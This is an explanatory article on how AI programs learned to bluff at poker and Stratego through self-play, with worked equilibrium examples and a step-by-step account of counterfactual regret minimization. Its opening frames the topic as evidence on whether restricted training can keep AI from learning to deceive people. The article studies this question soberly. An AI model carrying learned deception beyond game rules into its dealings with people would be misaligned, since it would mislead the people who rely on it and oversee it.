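# Bluffing without human data: how AI learned poker and Stratego by self-play, and what that means for restricted training

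## What are hidden-information games, and what does learning without human data mean?

In a hidden-information game, also called a game of imperfect information, at least one player knows something relevant that another does not. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and in the board game Stratego, they can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. Chess is not such a game, because both players see every piece. Financial markets, military conflict and negotiations also involve imperfect information, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. This is much of the reason computer scientists have spent decades studying card games.

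People who play these games bluff. They play a weak hand or piece the way they would play a strong one, and they gain if the opponent responds as if it were strong. Between 2015 and 2025, computer programs overtook the best humans at several forms of poker and then at Stratego, and these programs bluff too. All of them learned to do so by playing against themselves, without records of human games.

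This bears on AI safety because some researchers propose making AI safer through restricted training, which means training an AI only on data and environments that leave out people, and often the AI itself. They hope, in part, that an AI with no people to learn from cannot learn to deceive them. Programs that learned to bluff from little more than the rules of a game seem at first to count against that idea.

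### The rules of three games

Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker. Before each hand, one player puts in a small forced bet, the small blind, and another puts in the big blind, which is usually twice as large. Each player receives two private cards. Five public cards are then dealt face up in three stages: three cards (the flop), one card (the turn) and one card (the river). There are four rounds of betting, one before the flop and one after each stage. A player facing a bet may fold, which gives up the hand and any money they have put in, call, which matches the bet, or raise, which increases it. A player facing no bet may check, which passes the turn without putting in money. If two or more players remain after the last round, they show their cards and the best five-card hand wins the pot. A player can therefore win by holding the best cards or by getting everyone else to fold.

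"Heads-up" means that only two people play. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole-dollar amount from a minimum up to all their chips. Researchers report win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game. A player who folded every hand against an opponent who always raised would lose 750 mbb/game, and professionals commonly aim to win about 50 mbb/game from a weaker opponent.

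Stratego is a two-player war game on a ten-by-ten board with two impassable lakes in the middle. Each player first secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows. The players then take turns moving one piece, usually by a single square. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces and the lower-ranked one leaves the board, or both leave if their ranks are equal. The ranks run from the Marshal (10) down to the Scout (2), which can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line, and the Spy, which loses to almost everything but captures the Marshal if it attacks first. Bombs never move and destroy any attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or when the opponent has no legal move left.

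In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War, and the first to hold 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. There are no dice, and every army and fleet is equally strong, so a unit can push out a defender only with the support of other units, often another player's. Before each move, the players negotiate in private, then write their orders and reveal them simultaneously. Everyone can see the board, but the orders are hidden until they are revealed, and players may not know what others have promised one another. No rule obliges players to keep their promises. Researchers often use a variant called no-press Diplomacy, in which players exchange no messages.

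### Why secrets change what good play is

In chess, the right move is the one that leads to the best position, though it may be hard to find. That rule doesn't work in poker. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), the paper on their program Libratus, that the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to take it. A big bet with a strong hand earns a lot if the opponent suspects a bluff, but very little if the player bets big only with strong hands. So a player has to decide how often to take each action with every hand he might hold, not just the one he has.

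In game theory, an information set is all the game positions a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. Before the flop, a player holding two aces could be facing any of 1,225 opposing hands. These positions all belong to one information set, so the player must treat them alike. A strategy gives the probability of each available action at every information set. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

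Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of a hidden-information game. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), the paper on the six-player poker program Pluribus, treats it as a game with turns, in which one player secretly picks a shape and then the other picks. Because the second player can't see that choice, their three possible positions form a single information set. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the game is zero-sum, meaning that the players' gains and losses always add up to zero.

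Suppose one player in rock-paper-scissors throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices can always throw paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per round. If both players instead throw each shape a third of the time, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. The rock-heavy strategy has an exploitability of a quarter of a point per round.

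### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a minimum average payoff against any opponent. Let u(x, y) be player one's average payoff when she plays strategy x and her opponent plays y, so the opponent's payoff is −u(x, y). If E and F are an equilibrium pair, the opponent can't gain by switching from F to another strategy. Since she loses only what he gains, his switching can't lower her payoff, so u(E, y) is at least u(E, F) for every y. This guaranteed minimum, u(E, F), is called the value of the game.

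In a game that treats both players alike, the value is zero. Player one could copy her opponent's strategy F, and two identical strategies would break even. She cannot gain by switching from E to F, so E must earn her at least zero. By the same argument for her opponent, E earns her at most zero. A single hand of poker is not symmetric, because one seat is better than the other. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts the dealer's advantage in heads-up limit hold'em at between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. Players swap seats after every hand, so the advantage cancels out.

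The inequality holds for every y, so a player can work out E from the rules alone, without studying her opponent, and use it unchanged against a novice or a world champion. But E does not target an opponent's weaknesses. Against someone who always throws rock, the one-third mixture still only breaks even. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit from a weak opponent, because many of his mistakes lose him money even when nobody sets out to punish them. A player could depart from equilibrium to win more from him, but Brown and Sandholm warn in the Pluribus paper that this usually leaves the player open to exploitation in turn.

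"On average" matters because over a few hundred hands, anyone can lose through bad luck. Bowling and colleagues used this effect of luck to decide when a game is solved for practical purposes. They imagined a perfect adversary playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and calculated that even then, an exploitability below about 1 mbb/game would be too small to detect with confidence. Their limit hold'em strategy, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game.

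They also found that match results can be a poor measure of exploitability. An older program, Hyperborean 2009, lost only about 19 mbb/game to Cepheus, but a worst-case opponent could have won 441 mbb/game from it, more than half of what a player loses by always folding. Full-size no-limit hold'em and Stratego are too big for anyone to compute the worst case. Evidence about programs for those games therefore comes mostly from matches, which test a program only against the opponents it played.

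The guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from one another. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each pick one independently will probably end up unevenly spaced. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm dropped equilibrium as the goal and aimed to beat professionals instead. Diplomacy is even further from the conditions the guarantee requires, because it has seven players who can gang up on one another.

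### How large the games are

*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts about 6.3 × 10^164 game states in heads-up no-limit hold'em, where a state is a sequence of deals and bets as recorded by an observer who sees all the cards. It also counts about 6.4 × 10^161 information sets, the points at which a player must make a decision. Limit hold'em has only 3.2 × 10^14 information sets. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^535 states for Stratego, and the fair comparison is with the 10^164 states in no-limit hold'em.

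Most of poker's total comes from small differences in bet size. Johanson's figure is for blinds of $50 and $100 and stacks of $20,000. With blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400, the stacks are just as deep relative to the blinds, but the number of states falls to about 10^51 because there are far fewer whole-dollar bets to choose from. Treating a $101 bet as a $100 bet loses little, and poker programs rely heavily on this kind of simplification.

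The amount of hidden information is harder to shrink. A hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible private hands, roughly 10^3. Perolat and colleagues compare this with 10^66 possible Stratego deployments, which they describe as the number for each player, but that looks like the count for both armies together. One player's 40 pieces can be arranged in 40!/(8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) distinct ways, about 1.4 × 10^33. This matches the "over 10^33" that Sokota and colleagues report, and squaring it gives about 10^66. So the comparison is 10^3 against 10^33 for one player's hidden information, or about 10^6 against 10^66 for both players'. A poker program can track the probability of every hand its opponent might hold, but no computer could store a probability for every possible Stratego deployment.

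### Self-play and human data

Human data means records of human play or human language used as training input. A program can learn from such records by imitation, predicting what a person would do in each situation. In self-play, a program generates its own training data by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. Pluribus began by acting at random. After each simulated hand, the training algorithm checked which actions would have done better against the current strategies and made those actions more likely in later hands.

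Naive self-play fails on hidden-information games, as rock-paper-scissors shows. A program that always trains to beat its latest version will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, endlessly. Each method in the table has a way to stop this cycle. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) tracks how much better each action would have done at each information set and shifts probability toward the actions that would have done better; in its standard form, the average strategy over all rounds approaches equilibrium. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) alters the rewards so that play settles down. Ataraxos's training damps the cycling by keeping each change of strategy small enough.

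| System | Year | Game | Learning method | Human data | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 2015 | Heads-up limit hold'em | CFR+, a faster variant of CFR | None | Essentially solved |
| Libratus | 2017 | Heads-up no-limit hold'em | CFR, with finer solving during play | None | Superhuman |
| Pluribus | 2019 | Six-player no-limit hold'em | CFR, with search during play | None | Superhuman |
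| DeepNash | 2022 | Stratego | R-NaD with a neural network, no search | None | Human expert |
| Cicero | 2022 | Diplomacy with messages | Language model trained on human games, with planning | Yes | Top tenth of repeat players in an online league |
| Ataraxos | 2025 | Stratego | Damped self-play, with search based on estimates of the hidden pieces | None | Superhuman |

"None" in the human-data column means only that no human games or conversations went into training. People still wrote the rules into a simulator, chose the algorithm and decided what counted as winning, and a former Stratego world champion helped DeepNash's developers find weaknesses in successive versions.

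## Why does winning at poker require bluffing?

Bluffing follows from poker's payoffs, which helps explain how a program can learn it by playing itself. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a three-card version of poker whose optimal strategies include bluffs. He noted that people generally thought of bluffing as psychological and so out of reach of mathematics, and he disagreed. A game even smaller than Kuhn's shows why the payoffs lead to bluffing.

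### A game with one bet

Two players each ante 1 chip, so the pot holds 2. Player 1 draws a card that only he can see, which is equally likely to be a winning or a losing card. Player 2's card beats every losing card and loses to every winning one. Player 1 can check or bet 2 chips. If he checks, the better card wins the pot. If he bets, player 2 can fold and give him the pot, or call by putting in 2 chips, and then the better card wins all 6. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, analyzes the general form of this game and notes that similar situations arise in the last betting round of real poker.

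With a winning card, player 1 earns 1 chip by checking. He earns 1 by betting if player 2 folds and 3 if she calls, so he should always bet. He only has to decide whether to bet or check with a losing card.

If Player 1 never bets a losing card, Player 2 knows he has a winning card whenever he bets, so she folds. He wins 1 chip half the time and loses 1 chip half the time, for an average of zero. If he bets every card, she always calls. He then wins 3 chips half the time and loses 3 chips half the time, so his average is still zero. The table shows his average winnings for each combination.

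| | Player 2 folds to a bet | Player 2 calls a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 never bluffs | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 always bluffs | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 does better by bluffing some of the time. Let q be the probability that he bets a losing card. If player 2 always folds, he averages q, and if she always calls, he averages 1 − q. She will pick whichever is smaller, so he should make them equal by setting q = 1/2, which guarantees him 0.5 chips a hand. If she calls with probability c, he averages c by never bluffing and 1 − c by always bluffing, so she minimizes his best result by setting c = 1/2. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and the value of the game to player 1 is 0.5, compared with nothing if he never bluffed and she always folded.

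Bluffing makes money by raising what he earns on his winning cards. They now earn 2 on average instead of 1, because player 2 has to call some of his bets. The bluffs themselves do no better than checking. If he checks a losing card, he loses 1. If he bets it, he wins 1 half the time and loses 3 half the time, which also averages −1. A call costs her 2 chips for a chance at the 4 already in the pot, so she breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. He bets all his winning cards (half of all hands) and half his losing cards (a quarter of all hands), so one in three of his bets is a bluff. If he bluffed any less, she would do better to fold every time, and if he bluffed any more, she would do better to call every time.

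Ferguson and Ferguson give the general solution for an ante a, a bet b and a probability P that player 1 holds a winning card. With a losing card, he bluffs with probability (b/(2a + b)) · (P/(1 − P)). Player 2 folds to a bet with probability b/(2a + b), which doesn't depend on P. In an example from Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971), the bet equals the pot and player 1 holds the winning card a quarter of the time. He should then bluff with one losing hand in six, and she should call half his bets. These formulas hold only while P is below (2a + b)/(2a + 2b), which is two-thirds when the bet equals the pot. Above that, he can bet every hand and she should always fold.

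### Bluffing against someone who knows your strategy

Player 2 makes no mistakes in this game, and she can know exactly how often player 1 bluffs. *When to Hold ’Em* (Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela, 2021) makes the same assumption in a game with more hands. Each player antes $1 and secretly rolls a die, and the higher number wins. Player 1 may bet $1 or pass, and player 2 may call a bet or fold. Player 1 must write his strategy as a computer program, which player 2 reads before choosing hers.

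Player 1 can't make money by betting only on his highest rolls. Betting on 4, 5 and 6 loses an average of 1/36 of a dollar per hand, while betting only on 5 and 6, only on 6, or never breaks even. But if he bets on 5, 6 and 1, he earns 2/36 of a dollar per hand, even when player 2 knows his strategy and replies perfectly, because the only thing he needs to hide from her is his roll. At equilibrium, he always bets on 5 and 6 and bets on 1 two-thirds of the time, which raises his earnings to about 3.3/36 of a dollar per hand.

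### From baccarat to the minimax theorem

The French mathematician Émile Borel began the mathematical study of such games in the 1920s, starting from Joseph Bertrand's 1888 analysis of when to draw a card in baccarat. *A note on Bertrand's analysis of baccarat* (Ethier, 2021) recounts this history and concludes that Bertrand almost certainly took his results, without credit, from an 1881 paper by Badoureau. Borel saw that players might need to choose at random, but he couldn't prove that an optimal way of doing so always exists.

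John von Neumann proved that winning at poker requires bluffing. Stanford's *Von Neumann and the Development of Game* traces his interest in game theory to playing poker and wanting to describe bluffing mathematically. He presented his theory in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in 1928. *John von Neumann’s Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how he made the theory manageable by defining a strategy as a complete plan covering every situation a player might meet. Each player can then be thought of as making a single choice at the start, without knowing the other's, however long the game lasts.

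The minimax theorem concerns what happens when one player has to reveal his plan first. In the one-bet game, if player 1 has to announce a plan with no randomness in it, he can't guarantee more than 0, because player 2 will choose the reply that is worst for him. If player 2 has to announce such a plan first, player 1 can get 1. If they can announce probabilities instead, the order stops mattering, because player 1 can guarantee 0.5 and player 2 can hold him to 0.5, whoever goes first. Von Neumann proved that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. So heads-up poker has a value and an optimal strategy that guarantees it, though it took several more decades to find algorithms that could approximate one.

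In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel deserved credit for founding game theory because he had published first. Von Neumann had said in his 1928 paper that he learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs, and Kjeldsen finds the timing consistent with his account.

### Why the weakest hands make good bluffs

Both men also analysed poker itself, Borel in a 1938 book and von Neumann in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Ferguson and Ferguson compare their models in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. In each model, the players ante 1 chip and receive a random number between 0 and 1 as their hand. Player 1 may bet a fixed amount, and player 2 then calls or folds. If player 1 doesn't bet, he forfeits the pot in Borel's model, while in von Neumann's the players compare hands immediately.

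When the bet equals the pot, von Neumann's player 1 bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and checks everything in between. Player 2 calls with hands above 5/9. One in three of player 1's bets is a bluff, as in the one-bet game. Player 1 earns an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand.

Player 1 bluffs with the very worst hands rather than slightly better ones because the worst hands do worst after a check. Any hand below 5/9 is equally good as a bluff. Player 2 folds 5/9 of the time, which wins 1 chip, and otherwise calls with something better, which loses 3, for an average of −7/9. The strength of the hand matters only if player 1 checks. A hand of 0 always loses after a check, so it averages −1 and does better as a bluff. A hand of 0.3 beats three opposing hands in ten, so checking it averages −0.4, which is better than bluffing. The two options are equal for a hand of 1/9.

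The argument only works if a player who checks can still win the pot. In Borel's model, player 1 loses the ante by not betting. With a pot-sized bet, player 1 needs to bluff with half of the hands below 1/2, and against a perfect opponent it doesn't matter which half. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend the better half, from 1/4 up to 1/2, because these hands sometimes win if player 2 calls too often. For this reason they consider Borel's model a poor likeness of poker, and they are surprised that most later work, including Bellman and Blackwell's *Some Two-Person Games Involving Bluffing* (1949), extended it rather than von Neumann's.

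Von Neumann's player 1 doesn't need to randomize. He always bluffs when his number is below 1/9, and since player 2 can't see his number, this is as unpredictable to her as a random choice. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this depends on allowing only one bet size. If player 1 can choose among many sizes, he has to bluff at random with low hands.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's game has three cards, which later writers usually call jack, queen and king. Each player antes 1 chip and draws one card. Player 1 may bet 1 chip or pass. If he bets, player 2 calls or folds. If he passes, she may bet 1 chip, and he then calls or folds. If she also passes, the higher card wins the pot.

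Kuhn found every equilibrium. Player 2 has one optimal strategy, and player 1 has a family of them, one for each value of a number α between 0 and 1/3. The table gives the probabilities in the notation of *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on learning to exploit weak poker players.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bets at the start | α | 0 | 3α |
| Player 1 calls, after passing and facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
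| Player 2 bets after a pass | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Here too, players bluff only with the worst card. Nobody bets a queen, because an opponent with a jack would fold and one with a king would call, so the bet could only lose money. Both players bet one jack for every three kings. The ratio is lower than in the one-bet game because the bet is smaller. A caller puts in 1 chip to win 3 and breaks even if one bet in four is a bluff.

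The value of the game to player 1 is −1/18 of a chip per hand. This is easiest to check with α set to 0, so that he always passes on his first turn. His average results over the six possible deals are then −1 with a jack against a queen, −1 with a jack against a king, +2/3 with a queen against a jack, −4/3 with a queen against a king, +4/3 with a king against a jack and +1 with a king against a queen. These add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18. Kuhn attributed the disadvantage to player 1 having to act first.

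With α at 0, player 1 never bluffs, and this is still one of his optimal strategies, so good play doesn't always require both players to bluff. But player 1 loses on average when both play optimally. Player 2, who wins, has to bluff by betting a third of her jacks after a pass. If she never did, player 1 could bet every king and a third of his jacks, and fold every queen when she bet. He would then gain an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand whatever else she did. Giving up the bluff would therefore lower her average by 1/9 of a chip per hand, from a gain of 1/18 to a loss of 1/18.

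The same pattern holds with more than three cards. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives an exact equilibrium for Kuhn poker with any larger number of cards.

### When bluffing pays

In the one-bet game, player 1 knows something player 2 doesn't, player 2 sees his bet and can respond to it, and she loses whatever he wins. If any of these conditions is missing, bluffing is no longer profitable.

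Bluffing requires private information. If player 1's card is face up, player 2 calls whenever he bets a losing card, and he loses 3 chips instead of the 1 he would have lost by checking. He therefore stops betting losing cards and averages zero. If neither player can see the card, player 1 can still bet, but he can't bluff because he doesn't know whether his card is weak. Player 2 calls every bet, and player 1 again averages zero.

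Next, suppose player 2 can't see whether player 1 has bet. She must either give up the pot or stay in, which commits her to matching any bet. A bet with a losing card can no longer make her fold, so it gains him nothing if she gives up and loses him 2 extra chips if she stays in. He therefore bets only his winning cards and averages 1 chip per hand whichever she chooses, twice what he made by bluffing. He needed to bluff only because she could see his bets and fold.

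Finally, the players become partners if a sponsor pays player 1 whatever player 2 wins and charges him whatever she loses. He now wants her to call when he has a losing card and to avoid putting in more chips when he has a winning one. Both do best if he bets only losing cards and she calls every bet, which earns each of them 1 chip per hand on average. He is still betting a losing card, but it isn't a bluff, because she knows he wouldn't bet a winning one.

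Even when all three conditions hold, a bluff can risk too much to be worthwhile. Kuhn also solved his game for other bet sizes and found that when the bet is twice the ante, neither player bluffs and the value of the game is zero. Player 1 then always passes at first, so when player 2 holds a jack, player 1 is equally likely to have a queen or a king. If she bluffs, he calls with a king and she loses 3. Even if he always folds a queen, giving her 1, she averages −1, which is what she loses by passing. In the one-bet game, a bluff of the same size works because the opponent never holds a card that is sure to win.

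## How does counterfactual regret minimization learn to bluff from random play?

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the self-play algorithm behind Cepheus, Libratus and Pluribus, starts from random play and shifts probability toward the actions that would have done better. In the one-bet game from the previous section, this is enough to produce bluffing at the equilibrium rate.

A player's regret is how much more he would have won by using the best single strategy throughout, with his opponent's play unchanged. Algorithms that keep regret low existed before CFR, but they tracked a total for every complete plan a player might follow, and even small games have a huge number of plans. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10^86 plans without randomness, according to Bowling and colleagues. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced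 CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR keeps a separate regret for each action at each information set, and they proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at his information sets. An algorithm can therefore work on each information set separately, and the memory it needs grows only with the number of information sets.

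### The update rule

CFR first needs a value for each action a at an information set I. Take every way the game could end after the player chooses a at I. For each one, multiply three numbers:

- the probability that the cards and the other players' choices lead to that position in I
- the probability that play then continues to that ending, if everyone follows their current strategy after a
- the player's payoff at that ending

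The sum of these products is the counterfactual value v(I, a). It is calculated as if the player had been trying to reach I, so it leaves out the probability that his own earlier choices lead there. If that probability were included, a player who had stopped bluffing in the first betting round would learn nothing about how to follow up a bluff in the second.

Let v(I) be the average of these values under the player's current probabilities. The regret for action a in one iteration is v(I, a) − v(I), and the cumulative regret R(I, a) is the sum of these differences over all iterations so far. The algorithm then runs as a loop:

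1. Start with every R(I, a) at zero and every action equally likely.
2. Calculate the counterfactual values under the current strategies, and add each action's regret to its total.
3. Give each action the new probability max(R(I, a), 0) / Σ max(R(I, b), 0), where the sum runs over all actions b at I. If no action has a positive total, make them all equally likely.
4. Go back to step 2.

Step 3 is called regret matching. An action with twice the positive regret of another gets twice the probability, and an action with negative regret gets none.

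The algorithm outputs the average of its strategies over all iterations, rather than the final strategy. At each information set, it weights each iteration's strategy by the probability that the player's own earlier choices in that iteration would lead there. In the one-bet game each player acts at most once, so this is a plain average.

### Twelve iterations by hand

In the one-bet game, each player antes 1 chip and the bet is 2 chips. At equilibrium, player 1 bluffs with half his losing cards and player 2 calls half of player 1's bets.

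In iteration 1 everyone acts at random, so a bet is equally likely to come from a winning or a losing card. Player 2 breaks even by calling and loses 1 by folding. Player 1 bets half the time, so her counterfactual values are 0 for calling and −0.5 for folding, and her even mixture of the two is worth −0.25. Her regret is therefore +0.25 for calling and −0.25 for folding. Player 1 has positive regret for betting his winning cards, so from iteration 2 onward he always bets them. With a losing card, bluffing and checking both lose an average of 1, so he has no regret for either.

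In iteration 2, player 2 therefore calls every bet. Bluffing now loses 3 where checking loses 1, so player 1 stops bluffing in iteration 3. Every bet then comes from a winning card, so player 2 loses 3 by calling where she would lose 1 by folding. Her total for folding rises to 0.75, against 0.25 for calling, and in iteration 4 she calls only a quarter of the time. That makes bluffing profitable again, but player 1's total for bluffing is still negative and doesn't rise above zero until the end of iteration 6. In iteration 7 he bluffs with two-thirds of his losing cards, and then with all of them. Player 2, who has been folding every time, starts calling again in iteration 11.

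The table shows the probabilities used in each iteration and the cumulative regrets at the end of it.

| Iteration | Player 1 bluffs | Player 2 calls | Regret: bluff | Regret: check | Regret: call | Regret: fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
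| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −2.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.17 | −2.17 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | −1.17 | −1.17 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | −2.17 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | −3.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.33 | −3.26 | 1.38 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.33 | −2.82 | 1.66 | −0.17 |

Player 1 bets losing cards in iteration 7 because betting them would have earned more than checking them over the first six iterations. The calculation doesn't refer to bluffing or to what an opponent might believe.

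The current strategies don't converge. Player 1 never bluffs from iteration 57 to 76, and he bluffs with every losing card from iteration 84 to 100. But the averages approach one half.

| Iterations completed | Average bluffing probability | Average calling probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

### Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

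Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret after T iterations is at most Δ · n · √A · √T, where Δ is the gap between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, n is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of actions available at any of them. The average regret per iteration is therefore at most Δ · n · √A / √T, which shrinks toward zero as T grows. Halving this bound takes four times as many iterations.

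In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players makes their average strategies an approximate equilibrium. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives a version of this proof. Let g be player 1's average winnings over the whole run, and suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than g + ε on average against the strategies player 2 used. Facing each of those strategies in turn gives the same average result as facing her average strategy, so he can average at most g + ε against it. By the same argument for player 2, his average strategy guarantees him at least g − ε. These limits are 2ε apart, so if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy.

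After 100 iterations of the hand-worked run, the average regrets are 0.041 for player 1 and 0.042 for player 2, which add up to 0.083. Player 1's average strategy guarantees him 0.465 chips a hand, and player 2's limits him to 0.548. The difference between these two amounts is also 0.083, and the true value of the game, 0.5, lies between them.

With Δ = 6, n = 2 and A = 2, the bound guarantees only that player 1's average regret will be below 1.7 after 100 iterations, about forty times the actual figure. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes that CFR and related algorithms often do much better than their worst-case bounds.

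### What changes with more players

With three or more players, CFR still drives each player's average regret to zero, but the average strategies need not form an equilibrium. The proof above relied on player 2 losing exactly what player 1 wins.

CFR does approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a mediator picks one iteration at random and has every player use their strategy from it. No player could do better on average by committing to some other strategy before hearing the pick. But a real poker table has no mediator, so a program has to use its own strategy from the run against opponents who weren't part of that run.

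*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows how that can go badly in a small three-player game. Each of two players can attack the other or the third player, who can defend or relax. If the two attack each other while the third relaxes, nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if both attack the third player while that player relaxes, the third player takes two losses.

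Even the averaging can produce a poor strategy outside two-player zero-sum games. In Gibson's example of a two-player game that isn't zero-sum, play alternates between two pairs of actions. Neither player has any regret, yet whatever player 2 does, player 1's average strategy is worse than a third action he never uses.

Gibson also proved that CFR eliminates strictly dominated actions in games with any number of players, provided that opponents reach the relevant information sets often enough and that the algorithm rarely has to fall back on equal probabilities. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the opponents do. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with a jack is dominated, and so is folding a king. Once players stop making both mistakes, betting a queen becomes dominated too, and the proof also covers actions like this.

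Avoiding blunders is a much weaker guarantee than being unbeatable, but it may be enough to play poker well. Gibson's CFR-based program won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. MacQueen and Wright offer a further explanation. Their experiments with Leduc poker suggest that self-play arrives at strategies for which the multiplayer game behaves much like a collection of two-player zero-sum games, where the usual guarantee approximately holds.

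### Sampling instead of visiting every position

Basic CFR visits the whole game tree in every iteration, which is infeasible for large games. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this in their first experiments, which used a simplified limit hold'em that grouped similar hands together, leaving about 1.65 × 10^12 states. They dealt a random set of cards in each iteration instead of considering every deal, so each iteration visited only 18,496 states. After 200 million iterations, the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but the strategy's exploitability was below 13 mbb/game. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than two weeks on four processors, it was 2.2 mbb/game. These figures apply only to the simplified game. In real hold'em, an opponent could also exploit the differences between hands that the program treated as the same.

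In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues turned this into a general method called Monte Carlo CFR. It samples part of the game tree and divides each result by the probability of sampling it, so the result of a line of play sampled in one iteration out of ten is multiplied by ten. The sampled regrets are noisy, but on average they equal the true ones.

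The most useful sampled version of CFR, external sampling, picks the cards and the opponent's actions at random but tries all of the player's own actions. With 95% confidence, its regret bound is about seven times that of basic CFR, whatever the size of the game, but each iteration takes far less time. In a seven-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, a basic iteration took 110 seconds and an externally sampled one took 0.15 seconds. Libratus and Pluribus later used this kind of sampling to compute their blueprints, the coarse strategies for the whole game that they prepared before a match.

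### CFR+ and Linear CFR

In the hand-worked run, player 2's total for calling fell to −2.50, and until it recovered she kept folding to a player who was bluffing with every losing card. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, removed this delay by resetting every negative total to zero after each iteration. With this change alone, bluffing in the one-bet game returns in iteration 5 instead of 7, and calling returns in iteration 6 instead of 11. CFR+ also gives later iterations more weight in the average, because early play is close to random. In Tammelin's tests on one-card poker, its average strategy converged more than ten times faster than CFR's.

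The proven worst-case bound for CFR+ is no better than CFR's, so theory doesn't fully explain the speed-up. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) partly explain it in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* by proving that the CFR+ update rule also keeps regret low relative to a comparison strategy that changes over time. This suits self-play because the opponent keeps changing.

CFR+ still learns slowly when one action is far worse than the others. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives the example of three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration, the algorithm gives all three equal probability, for an average payoff of about −333,333. The first two actions therefore start with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, and later iterations change these totals by less than one point each. CFR+ needs 471,407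 iterations before it always picks the best action.

Linear CFR fixes this by weighting the regrets from iteration t by t, so the first iteration's influence fades much faster. It needs only 970 iterations in the same example. Pluribus used Linear CFR early in its training. Brown and Sandholm also found a related scheme, Discounted CFR, that beat CFR+ in every game they tested.

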